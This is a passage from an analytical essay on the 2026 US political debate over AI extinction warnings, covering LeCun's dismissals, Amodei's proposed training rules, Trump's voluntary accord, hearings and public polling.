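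The critics also disagree about whether the warnings are good for business. LeCun called them the "worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", while Marcus says they attract investors. Anthropic went public in mid-November, in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* calls the biggest initial offering in history. Investors clearly had not been frightened away, but the sale doesn't show that the warnings helped.

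Amodei's own proposals allow a rough check on the capture theory. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarizes five rules he asked Congress for on 30 November. Developers would have to assess the risks of training the most advanced models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would get the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they obeyed all five rules.

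Most of these proposals would burden Anthropic at least as heavily as they would a startup, which counts against LeCun's argument. Some of Amodei's other requests would help Anthropic. He wants to stop chip exports to China, where Anthropic has competitors, and to restrict distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another company's model. A power to block models could also affect developers of open models most, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Judging by his proposals, Amodei seems to believe in the danger and not to mind if the remedy hurts his rivals.

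Skeptics can also point to Anthropic's conduct. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but it plans to try a voluntary waiting period of 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's call to slow down with METR's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Amodei can reply that no company can safely slow down alone, which is a reasonable argument for a law but would also suit a company that doesn't want to stop.

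### What Washington did

President Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI has risks, but thought companies that beg for regulation might be offering a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

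At the end of the month Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang and the chief executives of Google and Meta. The signatories agreed that internal and external auditors should assess safety, but the accord is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump encouraged the industry to police itself. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company breaking its promises would endanger the public.

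Other officials kept asking about AI risk. On 5 October, four days after LeCun's interview appeared, the New York City Council heard sworn testimony from leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that none of the companies could say how big the risk is. Coxon and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also testified. Turner told the council that misaligned AI was "everyone's adversary" and might one day be more powerful than China, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

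The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. By early December, members of both parties were circulating bills and drafts that would set federal safety standards, require independent evaluation of the most advanced models, or make companies report incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. AP found no consensus about which ideas could become law, and lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state rules.

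Political factors are enough to explain why the US still had only a voluntary accord, even without scientists dismissing AI risk. Trump sees AI as vital to competition with China and to the stock market, and Congress passed little significant legislation of any kind in 2026. The White House had also asked Congress in March for a framework on children, electricity costs, copyright and censorship, so it had other priorities well before the argument over Coxon.

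The main arguments against regulation didn't depend on LeCun, though opponents could have quoted him. Trump's main argument was about China, as was that of the conservative commentator Scott Jennings, who complained of an "apocalyptic crowd" that moves from one issue to the next, in Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). Vance suspected the companies' motives, as LeCun does, but he said so more than two weeks before LeCun's interview. Huang's position is closest to LeCun's. He had called the extinction warnings nonsense in September, and in December he told lawmakers that the freedom to build with AI should not belong to "a handful of companies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*. Even so, he now wanted "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed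 models, and his company sells chips to anyone who builds either kind.

LeCun may have had a less direct influence. A president who calls a danger a hoax sounds less reckless if a Turing Award winner has been saying something similar for years, and officials don't always name the people who shaped their opinions. The public record doesn't rule out this kind of influence, but supports it only in the case of SB 1047, where politicians named the scientist they relied on.

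### Beyond the order of events

Rising attention doesn't prove that dismissal is harmless. If coverage of AI risk would have grown tenfold without ridicule, and ridicule cut the final amount by 40%, coverage would still have grown sixfold. Attention also produces dismissals, because journalists ask LeCun for comment when a warning is already news. Coverage and ridicule could therefore rise together even if each dismissal made editors slightly less interested in the subject.

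Few studies get around this problem, and I know of none that measures how a famous practitioner's dismissal of AI risk affects news coverage or legislators' votes. The closest is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), a field experiment by the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff. Working with a think tank, they emailed 7,355 US state legislators about AI policy and tracked who engaged with the material. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, so a vivid warning or a good joke about Mars might compete with a technical report for their attention. But none of the emails dismissed a risk, and following a link doesn't show how a legislator would vote. The same design could test dismissals by sending some legislators a practitioner's reasoned doubts and others the same practitioner's insults.

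Journalists may also misrepresent the field when they look for balance. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, contrasted LeCun's views with those of Aaron Scher of MIRI, who thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. Viewers could easily conclude that experts are either nearly certain of disaster or not worried at all, but most researchers in AI Impacts' surveys are somewhere in between. Scher did cite AI Impacts' median of 10%, but he described it as the chance that AI "kills us all", when the question also covered the loss of human control.

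### Did alarm harden positions?

Some politicians used the warnings against the people who gave them. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Moreno quoted Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product that might lead to their extinction. That is a fair question for a company about to sell shares. But Moreno also used Amodei's precise and honest statement of p(doom) as a reason to ask him to stop talking about it and talk about national security instead.

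Party identity also entered the argument. The Defense Department posted an image that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Townhall said that the left hates innovation and power. Talking Points Memo noted that critics of AI, most of them left-leaning, were refusing to believe Coxon and assuming that the companies were just trying to scare people. The writer shared much of their suspicion and compared the insiders' probability estimates to a late-night dormitory conversation, but thought the critics' response was too reflexive.

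Alarm does not explain all of this. Trump had opposed strict rules before Coxon said anything, and conservatives who distrust Anthropic had other reasons to do so. The disagreement also did not follow party lines neatly. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, worked with Democrats that September on a bill about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attended the same assembly in Washington about keeping AI under human control.

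Most of the public seems to have been worried about AI without relying on a theory of superintelligence. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'* reproduces a statement in which Sanders says that 46 of 47 communities voted in November to stop or limit new data centers. The figures are his own, and people vote against data centers for many reasons, including the price of electricity. A lawmaker who wants to restrain AI companies can therefore find support among voters who have never heard of LeCun and may not believe Coxon.
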